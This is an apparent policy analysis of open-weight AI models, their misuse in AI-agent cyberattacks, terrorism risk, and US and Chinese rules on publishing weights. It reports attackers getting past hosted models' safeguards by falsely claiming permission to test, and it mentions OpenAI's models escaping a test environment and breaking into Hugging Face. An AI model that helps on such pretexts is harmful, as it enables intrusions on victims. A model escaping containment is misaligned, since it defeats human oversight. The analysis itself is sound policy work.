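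At least nine of the attacks succeeded, as CrowdStrike confirmed that the group was active inside nine organisations after breaking in. CrowdStrike also told Kapko that it had either confirmed a break-in or found evidence for one, with moderate confidence, at about 70 percent of the targets. This gives the widely reported figure of 140, which includes cases that may turn out to be mistaken.

A hosted model would very probably have worked just as well for the group. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that the program's documentation suggests it can also connect to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Kapko doesn't say whether Vapor Panda downloaded DeepSeek's weights or used them through a hosted service, and the phrase "another commercial LLM" fits a paid service at least as well as a download. If the group used DeepSeek's own service, publishing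 the weights made no difference to the campaign, and DeepSeek could have closed the account.

DeepSeek would have had to notice the misuse of its model before it could respond. Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that attacks using Chinese models are harder to trace than attacks using Anthropic's or OpenAI's models, because the Chinese companies don't report criminal use of their products. Attacks using a downloaded copy are even harder to trace.

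### Criminals with the same tools

Criminals as well as spies used ARTEX. On 13 November, the FBI warned in *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) that the program allowed people "with minimal technical expertise" to run complex attacks on several targets at once. The alert describes attacks on South Korean financial institutions in which someone stole the personal information of about 67,000 people. According to iTnews, CrowdStrike thought an individual in China had probably carried them out. Google had also seen extortion gangs using the program since late August.

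The South Korean case is the clearest example here of AI helping a non-state actor do serious damage. It can't be used to measure uplift, because nobody has established what that person could have done without AI. Some of the help also comes from ARTEX rather than the model. ARTEX supplies the tools, the shared record and the division of labour. Its developer released it only in July 2026, so a comparison made when an older model came out could not have taken it into account. This supports Tse and colleagues' argument against judging a model only once, at release.

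The program has also proved hard to withdraw. Its developer removed the original on 8 October after reports of abuse, but Vapor Panda started using it nine days later. Modified copies and a paid version are still available. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, reports that the developer denied responsibility for other people's crimes.

Attackers who run ARTEX mostly choose DeepSeek's Flash models. The FBI attributes this to the models' low cost, their ability, and their lack of visible resistance when an attacker describes the work as penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). Stronger open-weight models were available. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reports that the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 had recorded no incidents involving Kimi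 K3, which it believes is too expensive for hackers to run.

A cheap model that is already available seems to be good enough for ordinary computer break-ins. These attackers would have lost little if Moonshot had never published Kimi K3. That could change once the strongest models become cheaper to run, or if more attackers want to write new exploits instead of relying on old passwords and known flaws.

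Criminals have used hosted models too. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarises a report in WIRED, describes four groups that attacked health-care organisations, governments and other targets between May and August. They mainly used versions of Anthropic's Claude, along with DeepSeek models, and often got past the safeguards by claiming they had permission to test the systems. Two of the groups, one Russian-speaking and the other Indonesian-speaking, showed less technical skill but still broke into several targets.

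These four groups may not be typical, since CrowdStrike could study them only because they had left their servers open to anyone on the web. More careful criminals might prefer a downloaded model. TeamT5's chief analyst, Charles Li, told the reporters that Western models are "highly sought-after" but that their safeguards take much more effort to get around. For criminals like these, the advantages of a downloadable model over a hosted one are probably less trouble and no risk of losing access in the middle of an attack.

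Some criminals avoid that trouble by stealing other people's access to AI services. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that Amazon's decoy computers recorded ARTEX agents searching for the keys that customers use to reach these services. The thieves ran their agents on stolen keys to find more keys. Stolen access is less dependable than a downloaded model because a company can cancel a key when it learns of the theft, but it costs the thief nothing and the account is in somebody else's name.

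CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October, with a day of the month left, according to Kapko. In *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*, Geller (2026) reports that the company also expects low-skilled hackers to become much more dangerous over the next year. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, and part of the increase may reflect better detection. But the FBI, which has no product to sell, has given a similar warning about people with little expertise.

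### What this implies about terrorists

Investigators have not attributed any of these attacks to a terrorist group. A group that wanted to disrupt a bank or steal a government's files could use the same program and models, which would cost less than recruiting hackers. Causing lasting physical damage is harder. Someone who breaks into a power company's office network still has to reach the equipment that controls the supply and understand how it works, and the theft of mail or customer records is not evidence that current models can do this for a beginner.

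Terrorists can also use AI for propaganda and translation, which require no dangerous abilities. Supporters of Islamic State circulated videos with AI-generated newsreaders in 2024. A model that can translate a business letter can also translate a recruitment message, and many people already have small models on their laptops that do this adequately. Tests for weapons knowledge or hacking skill wouldn't flag these models, and limits on future releases wouldn't remove existing copies, so a pledge to keep AI from terrorists can't credibly cover propaganda and translation.

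The two governments have more reason to worry about weapons work. In January 2025, Las Vegas police said that a soldier who blew up a vehicle outside a hotel had used ChatGPT to look for information about explosives. ChatGPT is a hosted service, so that case isn't evidence of what downloadable models add. Hadley's pilot for Tech Against Terrorism did include downloadable models with their refusals removed, and they answered nearly everything. But the pilot measured how models responded to testers, not whether the answers would have helped a terrorist build anything.

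Chan, building on remarks by Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief for part of the Biden administration, argues that the danger is nevertheless serious. Very capable models are cheap and widely available, and may let a small group without experts attempt what once required a military or a state. Because hundreds or thousands of agents can work in parallel, a few people could overwhelm the defences of a bank or utility. In biology, a model without adequate safeguards could guide an untrained person through obtaining materials and making a pathogen or toxin. It might also help that person spread the agent, which Chan says would otherwise be a key bottleneck.

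His argument concerns AI in general, not only downloadable models, and is largely about what could happen. The part about hacking fits the evidence of 2026 fairly well, since ARTEX does run many agents in parallel, but the part about biology has no comparable support in the public evidence. Even with AI and a laboratory equipped for them, most beginners in Hong's trial failed at tasks much easier than making a weapon.

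Qi Haotian, replying to Chan in the same collection, agrees that the threat is growing but thinks AI tools for designing organisms are most dangerous when combined with weak laboratory oversight, easy movement of materials across borders, and practical know-how shared online. Michael O'Hanlon, another contributor, wants suppliers to screen customers who seek advanced equipment for making DNA, which would hinder terrorists whichever AI model they used.

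Such obstacles give much less protection against hacking, because a hacker needs no controlled materials and the model can carry out the attack itself instead of explaining it to someone who may lack the practical skill. The sceptics' case is therefore much stronger for biological weapons than for hacking.

They also point out that very few people want to kill on a large scale. This keeps the number of attempts low, but AI could increase the danger without changing anyone's intentions. Suppose 1,000 people would start an epidemic if they could, but only one has the skill. If a model enabled ten of them to do it, there would be ten times as many capable attackers. These numbers are invented, and the trial gives no sign that mid-2025 models had an effect of this size. But the example shows why the rarity of such intent is weak reassurance if lack of skill is what has stopped the few people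 who have it.

### What defenders gain

People who defend computer networks also use open-weight models. In July 2026, one of these models helped in the investigation of a serious breach, in which OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. ChinaTechNews' *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026), drawing on CNBC, reports that Hugging Face first tried several leading closed models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but their safeguards hindered the investigation. Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, said that they "couldn't determine that we were trying to defend versus attacking".

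Hugging Face then switched to Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which didn't refuse to help investigate the attack. The company ran the model on its own computers, so it didn't have to send stolen passwords or evidence to an outside firm. Some of the criminals in CrowdStrike's study, by contrast, had persuaded Claude to help them by claiming to be defenders. These incidents suggest that a safeguard that relies on guessing a user's purpose will sometimes block an honest investigator and help someone who lies. They involved different models and requests, so they don't prove that safeguards do more harm than good.

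This example calls for a little caution because Hugging Face's business depends on open models, which gave it a reason to publicise the story, and it hasn't disclosed how much of the investigation GLM-5.2 did. A closed developer could have solved part of the problem by giving known security teams a version with fewer restrictions, as Anthropic did for selected organisations with Mythos Preview. But that wouldn't have kept the evidence on Hugging Face's own machines, and a small hospital or a company in a country without good relations with the US might never be given access.

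The case is a strong argument against withdrawing open-weight models, but a weaker one against delaying the most dangerous new ones. GLM-5.2 had been public for about a month and trailed the best closed models by several months in hacking ability, yet it was good enough for the job. A delay would hurt defenders more when they need to find unknown flaws before attackers do, because the strongest model has a real advantage in that work.

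### Where the third premise holds

The evidence supports different answers for different attackers. The entries below are judgements, since nobody has measured most of these effects.

| Attacker and purpose | Help beyond having no AI | Help beyond hosted models | Help beyond open models already published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled criminals breaking into networks | Large, mainly in speed and scale | Small: fewer refusals and no risk of a ban | Small so far, but larger for writing exploits |
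| Beginners breaking into networks | Probably large | Small to moderate | Small so far |
| Terrorists making propaganda | Some saving of time and money | Very little | Almost none |
| Terrorists seeking biological weapons | Probably modest in 2025, unknown for 2026 models | Unknown, and dependent on how well hosted models refuse | Unknown |

The third premise therefore holds for intrusion, extortion and data theft. It is established for criminals, and it is reasonable to assume that it also holds for any terrorist group with the same aims. It remains unproven for biological weapons, but these could kill so many people that governments have reason to act on weaker evidence than they would need for fraud.

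If the US–China pledge led to a limit on future releases, the limit would do little about the attacks that companies and the FBI recorded this autumn, because cheap models already give intruders much of what they seem to want. It would be useful for restricting abilities that published models don't yet have or that few attackers can afford, such as running a long attack reliably without an expert or guiding a beginner through difficult laboratory work. Governments would have to decide on such a limit from tests and trials, because evidence of misuse will usually come only after a developer has published the weights.

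## Why Washington favours open releases, and what it restricts

The US government encourages American companies to publish model weights, and as of July 2026 it had placed no restrictions on open models, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. The fourth premise of the argument against the pledge, that neither government will limit publication, is therefore nearly true for American models. Washington has restricted closed models and threatened to sanction Chinese developers of open ones, but neither policy does much to stop terrorists from obtaining a published model.

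### The case for open models in the Action Plan

The White House set out its policy in the AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025. The section on open models, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), begins with practical reasons. Startups can adapt an open model without depending on the company that made it. Many businesses and governments hold sensitive data that they can't send to an outside firm. Academic researchers often need the weights to do rigorous experiments, including safety research such as TamperBench's attacks on 21 models, which nobody could have run through a chat window.

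The White House also makes a foreign policy case for open models. It argues that they "could become global standards in some areas of business" and in research, which gives them "geostrategic value", so the United States needs leading open models "founded on American values". Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) called this support unexpected, because some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from knowledge Americans shared. The White House seems to have decided that having the rest of the world build on Chinese models would be worse.

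That fear has some basis. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes a feedback loop in which wide use of Chinese models leads to improvements, which attract more users. The commission's *Two Loops* (2026) reports that people had made more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026, the largest such family on Hugging Face. Price also attracts users. A speaker in Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* estimates that Chinese models offer "something like 90%" of an American model's capabilities at a fraction of the cost. Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models* notes that American startups use Chinese models too, though larger companies are more hesitant. Once a company has fine-tuned a Qwen model and built its software around it, moving to an American model means redoing much of that work.

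The plan's remedies are all forms of support. The government would make it easier for academics and startups to rent computing power and encourage small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models. The decision to publish a model remains "fundamentally up to the developer", and the section doesn't specify a level of danger at which a developer should withhold one.

Elsewhere in the plan, the White House accepts that the most powerful models may soon help people carry out cyberattacks or develop weapons. It asks CAISI to test such models with their developers, and wants laboratories that receive federal money to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers. It also expects the risks in American frontier models to be "a preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon have. The plan does not mention that if Chinese developers publish models with those risks, anyone will be able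 to download them.

Bessent held to this policy in September 2026, the month he led talks with Beijing on AI safety. On 15 September he told Congress that developing more open-source AI in America was key to pushing back against China, according to *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* (Revell, 2026). A day earlier, Williams (2026) had warned in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that the American bet on frontier models could be losing to a cheaper, open alternative. Bessent's testimony is one more reason to think that "these models", in his May statement about non-state actors, meant closed ones. If he had meant any model with dangerous abilities, he would have been asking American companies to release more open models while promising to keep them from terrorists.

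### The advice to monitor and wait

The preference for openness predates the Trump administration. In October 2023 President Biden asked the Commerce Department to study powerful models with widely available weights. The department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, received 332 public comments and published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* in July 2024. The report advised against restricting such models for the time being. NTIA found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be.

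NTIA proposed a procedure for deciding later whether to restrict open models. For each risk, the government would choose something to measure, set a threshold, and prepare possible responses. If a measurement crossed its threshold, officials would weigh the added risk of open models against their added benefit. They might then limit publication or take other action, such as controlling materials needed to make a weapon. The agency wanted strong evidence before the government restricted access to weights, because such limits would burden everyone who works with open models.

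It also warned against judging models by size. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 outperformed the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on several tests. Some AI tools for designing biological molecules have only hundreds of millions of parameters. A rule for models above a certain size would miss these tools, which a malicious biologist might find more useful than a chatbot.

The weakness in this approach is timing, as NTIA acknowledged. Evidence that a model is dangerous may appear only after its release, but restrictions work best before an open model has the ability in question. The agency therefore proposed watching closed models for early warning, and it called the time before open models catch up the "policymaking runway". Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview in April 2026 was such a warning, and the runway for writing exploits turned out to be less than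 five months. A government that needs months to collect evidence and more months to write a rule would not finish in that time, so it would have to agree on the threshold and the response before the warning came.

NTIA also objected that the risks will persist whatever the United States does if other countries that can build such models don't restrict them. Investment and talent might also move abroad. Both are good arguments against the United States adopting a limit alone, but they would be much weaker if the talks led China to adopt the same one.

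### What the law allows

US export controls generally do not cover published information. Under the Export Administration Regulations, which govern trade in commercial technology with military uses, a company may need a licence to send a controlled technical file to a single customer abroad. If the company posts the same file on a public website, the regulations usually stop applying to that file. This exclusion is sensible for scientific papers, since a reader still has to build whatever the paper describes, but someone who downloads a model's weights already has the working product.

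In January 2025, during its last week in office, the Biden administration put model weights under export control for the first time, but only those of certain advanced closed models. *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, confirms that the rule did not cover weights freely available to the public.

Open releases would even have loosened the control on closed models. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that the rule did not cover a closed model trained with fewer operations (single steps of arithmetic) than the most advanced published one. If that published model had taken 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, a company could have exported the weights of a closed model that took 4 × 10²⁶ without needing a licence under this rule. The logic is that guarding a closed model achieves little if anyone can download a stronger one. But computing is a rough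 measure of danger, and a closed model trained with less of it could still be better at hacking.

The Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS, justified the rule partly by the danger that the US–China pledge is meant to address. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cited intelligence assessments that AI could help people without expertise to develop weapons of mass destruction, and a Homeland Security finding that this applied to non-state actors as well as states. Yet a terrorist is much more likely to download a published model than to steal the weights of a closed one, so the rule left the easier route unrestricted. The bureau may have thought that open models were still too weak to matter.

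Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, and in that same week the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

A ban on publishing weights could also be challenged under the First Amendment. Some of those who wrote to NTIA argued that it protects the sharing of weights, as some courts have held that it protects software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court ruled that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A court might give weights less protection, or none, because nobody can read a table of 100 billion numbers and learn what its author thinks, as a programmer can with source code. Even if a court did protect weights, the government could more easily defend a ban limited to models that had failed a test for weapons work than a general ban. An American negotiator who promised a ban in the talks therefore could not be sure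 that it would survive in court.

### The order against Fable and Mythos

The government's most forceful action against any AI model was against two closed ones, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The export order of 12 June 2026 led Anthropic to disable both, three days after Fable's release. On 26 June the government agreed to let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted all controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as the first major use of export law against AI models rather than chips.

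The stated worry was misuse by military and intelligence agencies in China, Russia and elsewhere, so even this order was not mainly about terrorists. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that, in return for the order's withdrawal, Anthropic agreed to detect and fix security risks, to work with the government on how it would release these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick also said that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). "Approve" suggests something close to a licence, although one was no longer formally required. Testing of AI models under an order of 2 June had been voluntary.

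Anthropic can do most of what it promised only because it runs the models itself. A company that had published its weights could still discuss future releases with the government, but it could not report malicious activity because it would not see it.

The order therefore gave companies an odd incentive to publish their models' weights, because a company can be ordered to withdraw a closed model but cannot recall published weights. American companies keep their strongest models closed for commercial reasons, so few are likely to publish one just to escape supervision. But so far the controls have applied to the developers that were already easiest to supervise.

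OpenAI also limited an early release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners after talking to the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the need for testing but objected to "the government picking the customers", according to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*. His complaint has some merit for ordinary products, but somebody has to decide who first gets a model that can break into banks, and Anthropic had made that choice alone in April.

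### Pressure on Chinese developers

American officials began discussing limits on Chinese open models in July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3 and Alibaba released Qwen 3.8 Max. Their main complaint was copying. On 21 July Bessent said the administration supported open-source models but not theft, and that Americans were finding "watermarks" of US models in many Chinese ones. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Eyes Sanctions Over Chinese AI Model 'Theft'* quotes him threatening sanctions and suggesting that companies might have to tell customers when they use a Chinese model. The next day he added that "open source is not open season on American IP". *US says Chinese companies could face sanctions for AI intellectual property theft* (Güldoğan, 2026) reports that he also raised the possibility of putting offending firms on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell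 them. ChinaTechNews reported that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot the same week of using Anthropic's technology to build Kimi.

Members of Congress have tried to restrict the use of Chinese models. The No Adversarial AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in June 2025, would bar federal agencies from using AI made in China and a few other countries, with some exceptions. Earlier that year, Senator Josh Hawley proposed banning imports of Chinese AI technology. In July 2026, according to ChinaTechNews, lawmakers were discussing limits or closer scrutiny for American organisations that use Chinese systems.

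These measures might achieve their own purposes, but they would do little about terrorists.

| Measure | What it would mainly do | Effect on a terrorist who wants the model |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions on a developer | Cut it off from American business | None on models already published |
| Entity List | Make American chips and technology harder to buy | Might weaken or delay later models |
| Telling customers | Let buyers avoid Chinese models | None |
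| Ban on federal use | Keep the models off government computers | None |
| Import ban | Make downloading illegal for Americans | Little, since he already plans worse crimes |

An import ban would also raise the free-speech problem again. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. A researcher studying a Chinese model could argue that the same principle protects downloading it, though a court might well treat a working program differently from a pamphlet.

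Bessent gave a security reason only after the Shenzhen summit. On 20 November he claimed that every AI-based attack came from "dangerous" Chinese models. This was too sweeping, since CrowdStrike had described criminal groups that mainly used Anthropic's Claude. According to AsiaOne, he defended restrictions on chips, but he did not call for limits on publishing models. Nvidia's H200 would remain the most advanced chip that China could buy under licence, and the new limits on renting chips abroad would stay.

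Chip controls are Washington's closest equivalent to a limit on what Chinese developers can publish, because a company with fewer chips will probably train weaker models. The controls may also encourage those companies to release their weights. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* points out that a Chinese startup short of chips struggles to serve its users and train its next model at the same time. If it releases the weights, other people can run the model on their own chips.

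### Why limits on Chinese models look like trade policy

A Chinese official could test whether an American limit is about safety by asking whether it would still apply if an American company published the same model. The measures Washington discussed in 2026 would not apply in that case. An American developer could publish a model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3 without facing sanctions or a ban on federal use, and the Action Plan would encourage the developer to publish it.

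The way American officials talk about Chinese models would strengthen this suspicion. Herald Business' *US Treasury chief vows probe into Chinese AI models over IP theft* reports that Bessent compared them to "counterfeit goods". It also reports that on the day Bessent first threatened sanctions, the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said Washington would look at how China was "proliferating AI development" and make sure that American companies could compete on a level playing field. American AI executives had also warned that Chinese models threatened both security and their own business, according to a Wall Street Journal report that MeriTalk cites. A security warning can be true even if it helps the company that gives it, but Beijing has little reason to separate the security motive from the commercial one when American companies and officials keep mentioning them together.

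Washington has some reasons to treat Chinese models differently. The Action Plan asks CAISI to check foreign systems for back doors, hidden features that would let someone else control or spy on a computer. An American power company might reasonably worry more about a Chinese back door than an American one. But back doors endanger the people who install a model, while a terrorist who downloads one endangers everyone else, and he can do as much harm with an American model as with a Chinese one. A limit meant to stop him would have to depend on what a model can do, regardless of where it was made.

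### The dispute over limits

Supporters of open models come from business, research and civil society. VentureBeat's *Why open-source AI became an American national priority* sets out the view of Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, whose company depends on open releases. The Open Technology Institute, which sells no comparable product, welcomed the NTIA's advice to monitor in New America's *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models’ Importance to America’s Economy* (2024). Interconnects' main argument is that open models let many more people research how AI behaves.

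Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended open models in July 2024. He argued that keeping models closed would not stop rival states, whose spies could steal models that fit on a thumb drive. He expected governments and large institutions to prevail against smaller attackers because they could run the same models on far more computers. The theft argument has little bearing on terrorists. The computing argument is stronger, but it assumes that the victim is large. Attackers could instead choose a small hospital, which can't run thousands of AI agents to look for holes in its systems as a bank can. A year later Zuckerberg was more cautious, writing that Meta would have to be careful about what it published.

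Those who want limits mostly ask for narrow ones. McGuire, the former Biden official, would prevent the release of models with certain dangerous capabilities. Supporters of restriction told NTIA that limits on models trained on biological data could make it harder to design a weapon. The agency thought targeted restrictions would have fewer drawbacks than broad ones.

A narrow limit would preserve most of the Action Plan's practical benefits. Nearly all startups, hospitals with private records and university researchers could manage with models below the danger threshold, although security teams would sometimes lose the strongest tool. The plan's foreign-policy goal would suffer more. If an American company held back its best open model and a Chinese company published an equally dangerous one, foreign customers would have another reason to build on the Chinese model, and terrorists could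 still download a dangerous model. Washington's strongest reason to refuse a limit therefore depends on what Beijing lets its own developers publish.

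## Why Beijing favours open releases, and the limits it has drafted

Chinese developers publish most of the strongest open-weight models, so whether anyone limits publication depends more on Beijing than on Washington. Beijing has good commercial and strategic reasons to let the releases continue, but in October 2026 it proposed adding its most advanced models to a list of controlled exports. Its Commerce Ministry gave misuse by non-state actors as one reason. As drafted, though, the controls would still let a company publish the weights of a restricted model almost as soon as it reported the release.

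### What Beijing gains

The Chinese government wants AI in factories, hospitals and public offices as well as in chatbots. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set a target of more than 70 percent adoption for AI devices and agents by 2027. Open models make that target cheaper to reach. A machine-tool maker can download a Qwen model, fine-tune it on its own manuals and run it in the factory, without paying for each question or sending its designs to another company's cloud.

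Openness has also won users abroad who might not have trusted a closed Chinese service. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026; MOFCOM is China's Commerce Ministry), Chinese companies gave up revenue by publishing their models but gained trust, wide adoption and a recognisable brand. Graham Webster, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, writes in Tech Policy Press that foreign companies building on Qwent might buy more from Chinese cloud providers, and that the attention open releases attract helps startups find investors and staff. He also suggests that people who build on Chinese technology might see China more favourably, though this is harder to show.

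American chip controls give Beijing another reason to favour open releases. These releases ease the shortage of chips for serving customers. They also threaten the high prices American companies charge, because the models are capable and cost little to run. Webster suggests that this threat may appeal to leaders who want to respond to the controls.

Webster doubts that Beijing will eventually stop open releases for fear that dissidents will use them, as some observers expect. People in China have to verify their identity to get online and to use the platforms that reach large audiences, the state monitors those platforms, and developers build some political restrictions into their models. A dissident could probably train those restrictions out of a downloaded model, much as an attacker removes refusals, but would still have to get the message past the other controls. Because few other governments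 watch their internet so closely, Beijing may feel safer from published models than foreign governments do, and it has less reason to restrict a product if most of the harm happens elsewhere.

### Xi's speech and the safety frameworks

On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot began offering Kimi K3, Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He told his audience to seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source" (The Wire China, 2026). He also asked them to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability", and closed by calling for better measures against loss of control.

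Webster concludes that Beijing was embracing open models but had not yet decided how to balance them against security. Webster thinks some commentators misread the line about open source as a decision to keep publishing whatever the risk. Xi has paired development with security since at least 2014, and a 2023 regulation on generative AI requires equal emphasis on both. The phrase "open source and openness" comes from a 2017 government plan, written before large language models existed, and originally meant sharing technology in general.

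His reading fits the timing. Reuters had reported on 7 July that Beijing was considering export controls on Chinese AI models, according to *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from FDD, a hawkish Washington think tank. So officials were already discussing limits when Xi praised open source.

Webster also infers that officials did not regard DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk, because the government can stop a Chinese company from releasing weights, by law or by other means, and it allowed these releases. The same inference could extend to GLM-5.3, whose release is stronger evidence of Beijing's tolerance because the model came close to Claude Mythos Preview at writing exploits. But officials may not have understood how capable it was, since the most detailed outside tests came out after the release.

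China's main official statement on AI risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which experts draw up under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. The second edition, from September 2025, warned that flaws in an open base model can spread to models built on it, and that open models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. A third edition followed in September 2026. Both editions are guidance, so ignoring them is not in itself illegal.

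### The October draft

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the July 2025 edition, which added several technologies for making lithium-ion batteries. ChinaTalk describes the catalogue as a list of technologies, such as rare-earth processing, in which Chinese dominance gives Beijing leverage over other countries. The catalogue has covered some software since 2020, when Beijing added algorithms after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok.

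On 16 October 2026 the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's technology export catalogue: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, counts six bans and 17 restrictions among the AI entries.

The AI bans would cover technology for AI-assisted cyberattacks and for generating and mutating malicious code, agents for certain highly sensitive settings, and models trained on "core data", the most closely guarded category of data under Chinese law. Some of the bans would apply only to uses against or within critical infrastructure, defence or central government systems. AI tools for finding software flaws would need a licence instead, because defenders use them too.

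It is unclear whether these bans would cover a general model that is good at hacking. Jincheng Tongda & Neal advise companies to check what a product was designed for as well as what it can do, and suggest that a system built mainly for a sensitive use may belong in a stricter class. On that reading, the bans are much more likely to cover a purpose-built attack program like ARTEX than GLM-5.3, which programmers use for ordinary work. But the hackers who used ARTEX depended on general models to run it.

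General models come under a separate entry for the "core technology" of large models, which includes weights, training checkpoints, source code and methods for faster training. A company would need a licence to export these if the model met any one of three tests:

- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It is at a "global leading" level, which means among the world's top ten.

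No Chinese model released by 20 October is thought to have met the computing test. ChinaTalk cites estimates from Epoch AI that put the largest at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. The design of Chinese models partly explains this. A common approximation for the computing that training requires is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in its training data. Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters at a time, so Moonshot would have had to train it on about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations.

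The size test counts all of a model's parameters, so Kimi K3 does meet it, as do Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. No model from DeepSeek or Z.ai met it in October, and ChinaTalk notes that a developer could deliberately stay below 2 trillion parameters. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the open-weight model with the best hacking results, would therefore meet neither numerical test.

It would probably not escape the ranking test, which is very broad. A model could fall under control by ranking highly on any one of overall performance, specialised skills, worldwide use, safety or training efficiency. The ministries do not say whose rankings count, and rankings often disagree.

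The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the size test applies to models trained on "important data", meaning information whose leak could endanger national security or the economy. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal treats training on such data as a separate ground for control, with its own exceptions, for instance when the data is lawfully public. The firm works from the Chinese annex and is more likely to be right. The difference matters because most developers could avoid a rule that applied only to models trained on sensitive data.

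### Does uploading weights count as an export?

A company would need an export licence to open-source a new restricted model, but it would get the licence automatically. The Commerce Ministry explained this in answers that IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reprinted in full. The ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. Open-sourcing AI technology is on its list of exports that qualify for automatic licences, under which a company can "basically" export as soon as it reports. OhmyNews' *중국, AI 모델·에이전트 기술 수출 제한한다* describes the arrangement the same way. Technology that is already public would fall outside the controls.

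| What a company does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft | Who gets the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Sells access through a website or programming interface | Not a technology export | Nobody outside the company |
| Runs it on its own cloud abroad | Export with an automatic licence | Nobody outside the company |
| Gives the weights to one foreign customer | Export that needs an ordinary licence | That customer |
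| Publishes the weights | Export with an automatic licence | Anyone |
| Leaves up weights it has already published | Outside the controls | Anyone |

The ministry would also exempt lightweight versions that run on a user's own device. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn that the ministry has not defined these versions, so a company can't avoid the rules just by calling its product a device model.

A Chinese company that wanted to give a restricted model to a single foreign bank would thus face closer review than one that released the same model to everybody. American export law has a similar gap for published files. If the aim is to keep models from terrorists, the closer review applies to the safer release, because a bank can sign a contract and protect its copy, while nobody can vet the people who download a public one.

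Even with an automatic licence, a company has to report a release first, so officials would know about it in advance. They could also later remove open-sourcing from the list of automatic cases without designing a new system. Automatic licences are available only for restricted technologies, and banned ones can't be licensed at all. If officials decided that a model's hacking ability put it under one of the bans, its developer apparently could not publish it.

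Part of the system is already in force. Since 16 October, companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, including exports they had begun but not finished. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this in earlier revisions of the catalogue. The published triggers for registration include licensing model weights for use abroad but do not expressly include open releases. The registration form has a question about exports without a contract, which may be meant to cover open releases.

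At least two developers seem to have taken it that way. On 22 October an account run by China's state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing, all in less than a week, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. The next day MiniMax's shares rose by nearly 17 percent and those of Zhipu, Z.ai's developer, by more than 8 percent, 世界新聞網's *中國兩大AI模型完成登記 開放海外授權* reported. Investors had apparently feared stricter rules. The state account's report was meant to reassure people, so it shows how Beijing wanted the rules to look as much as how they will work.

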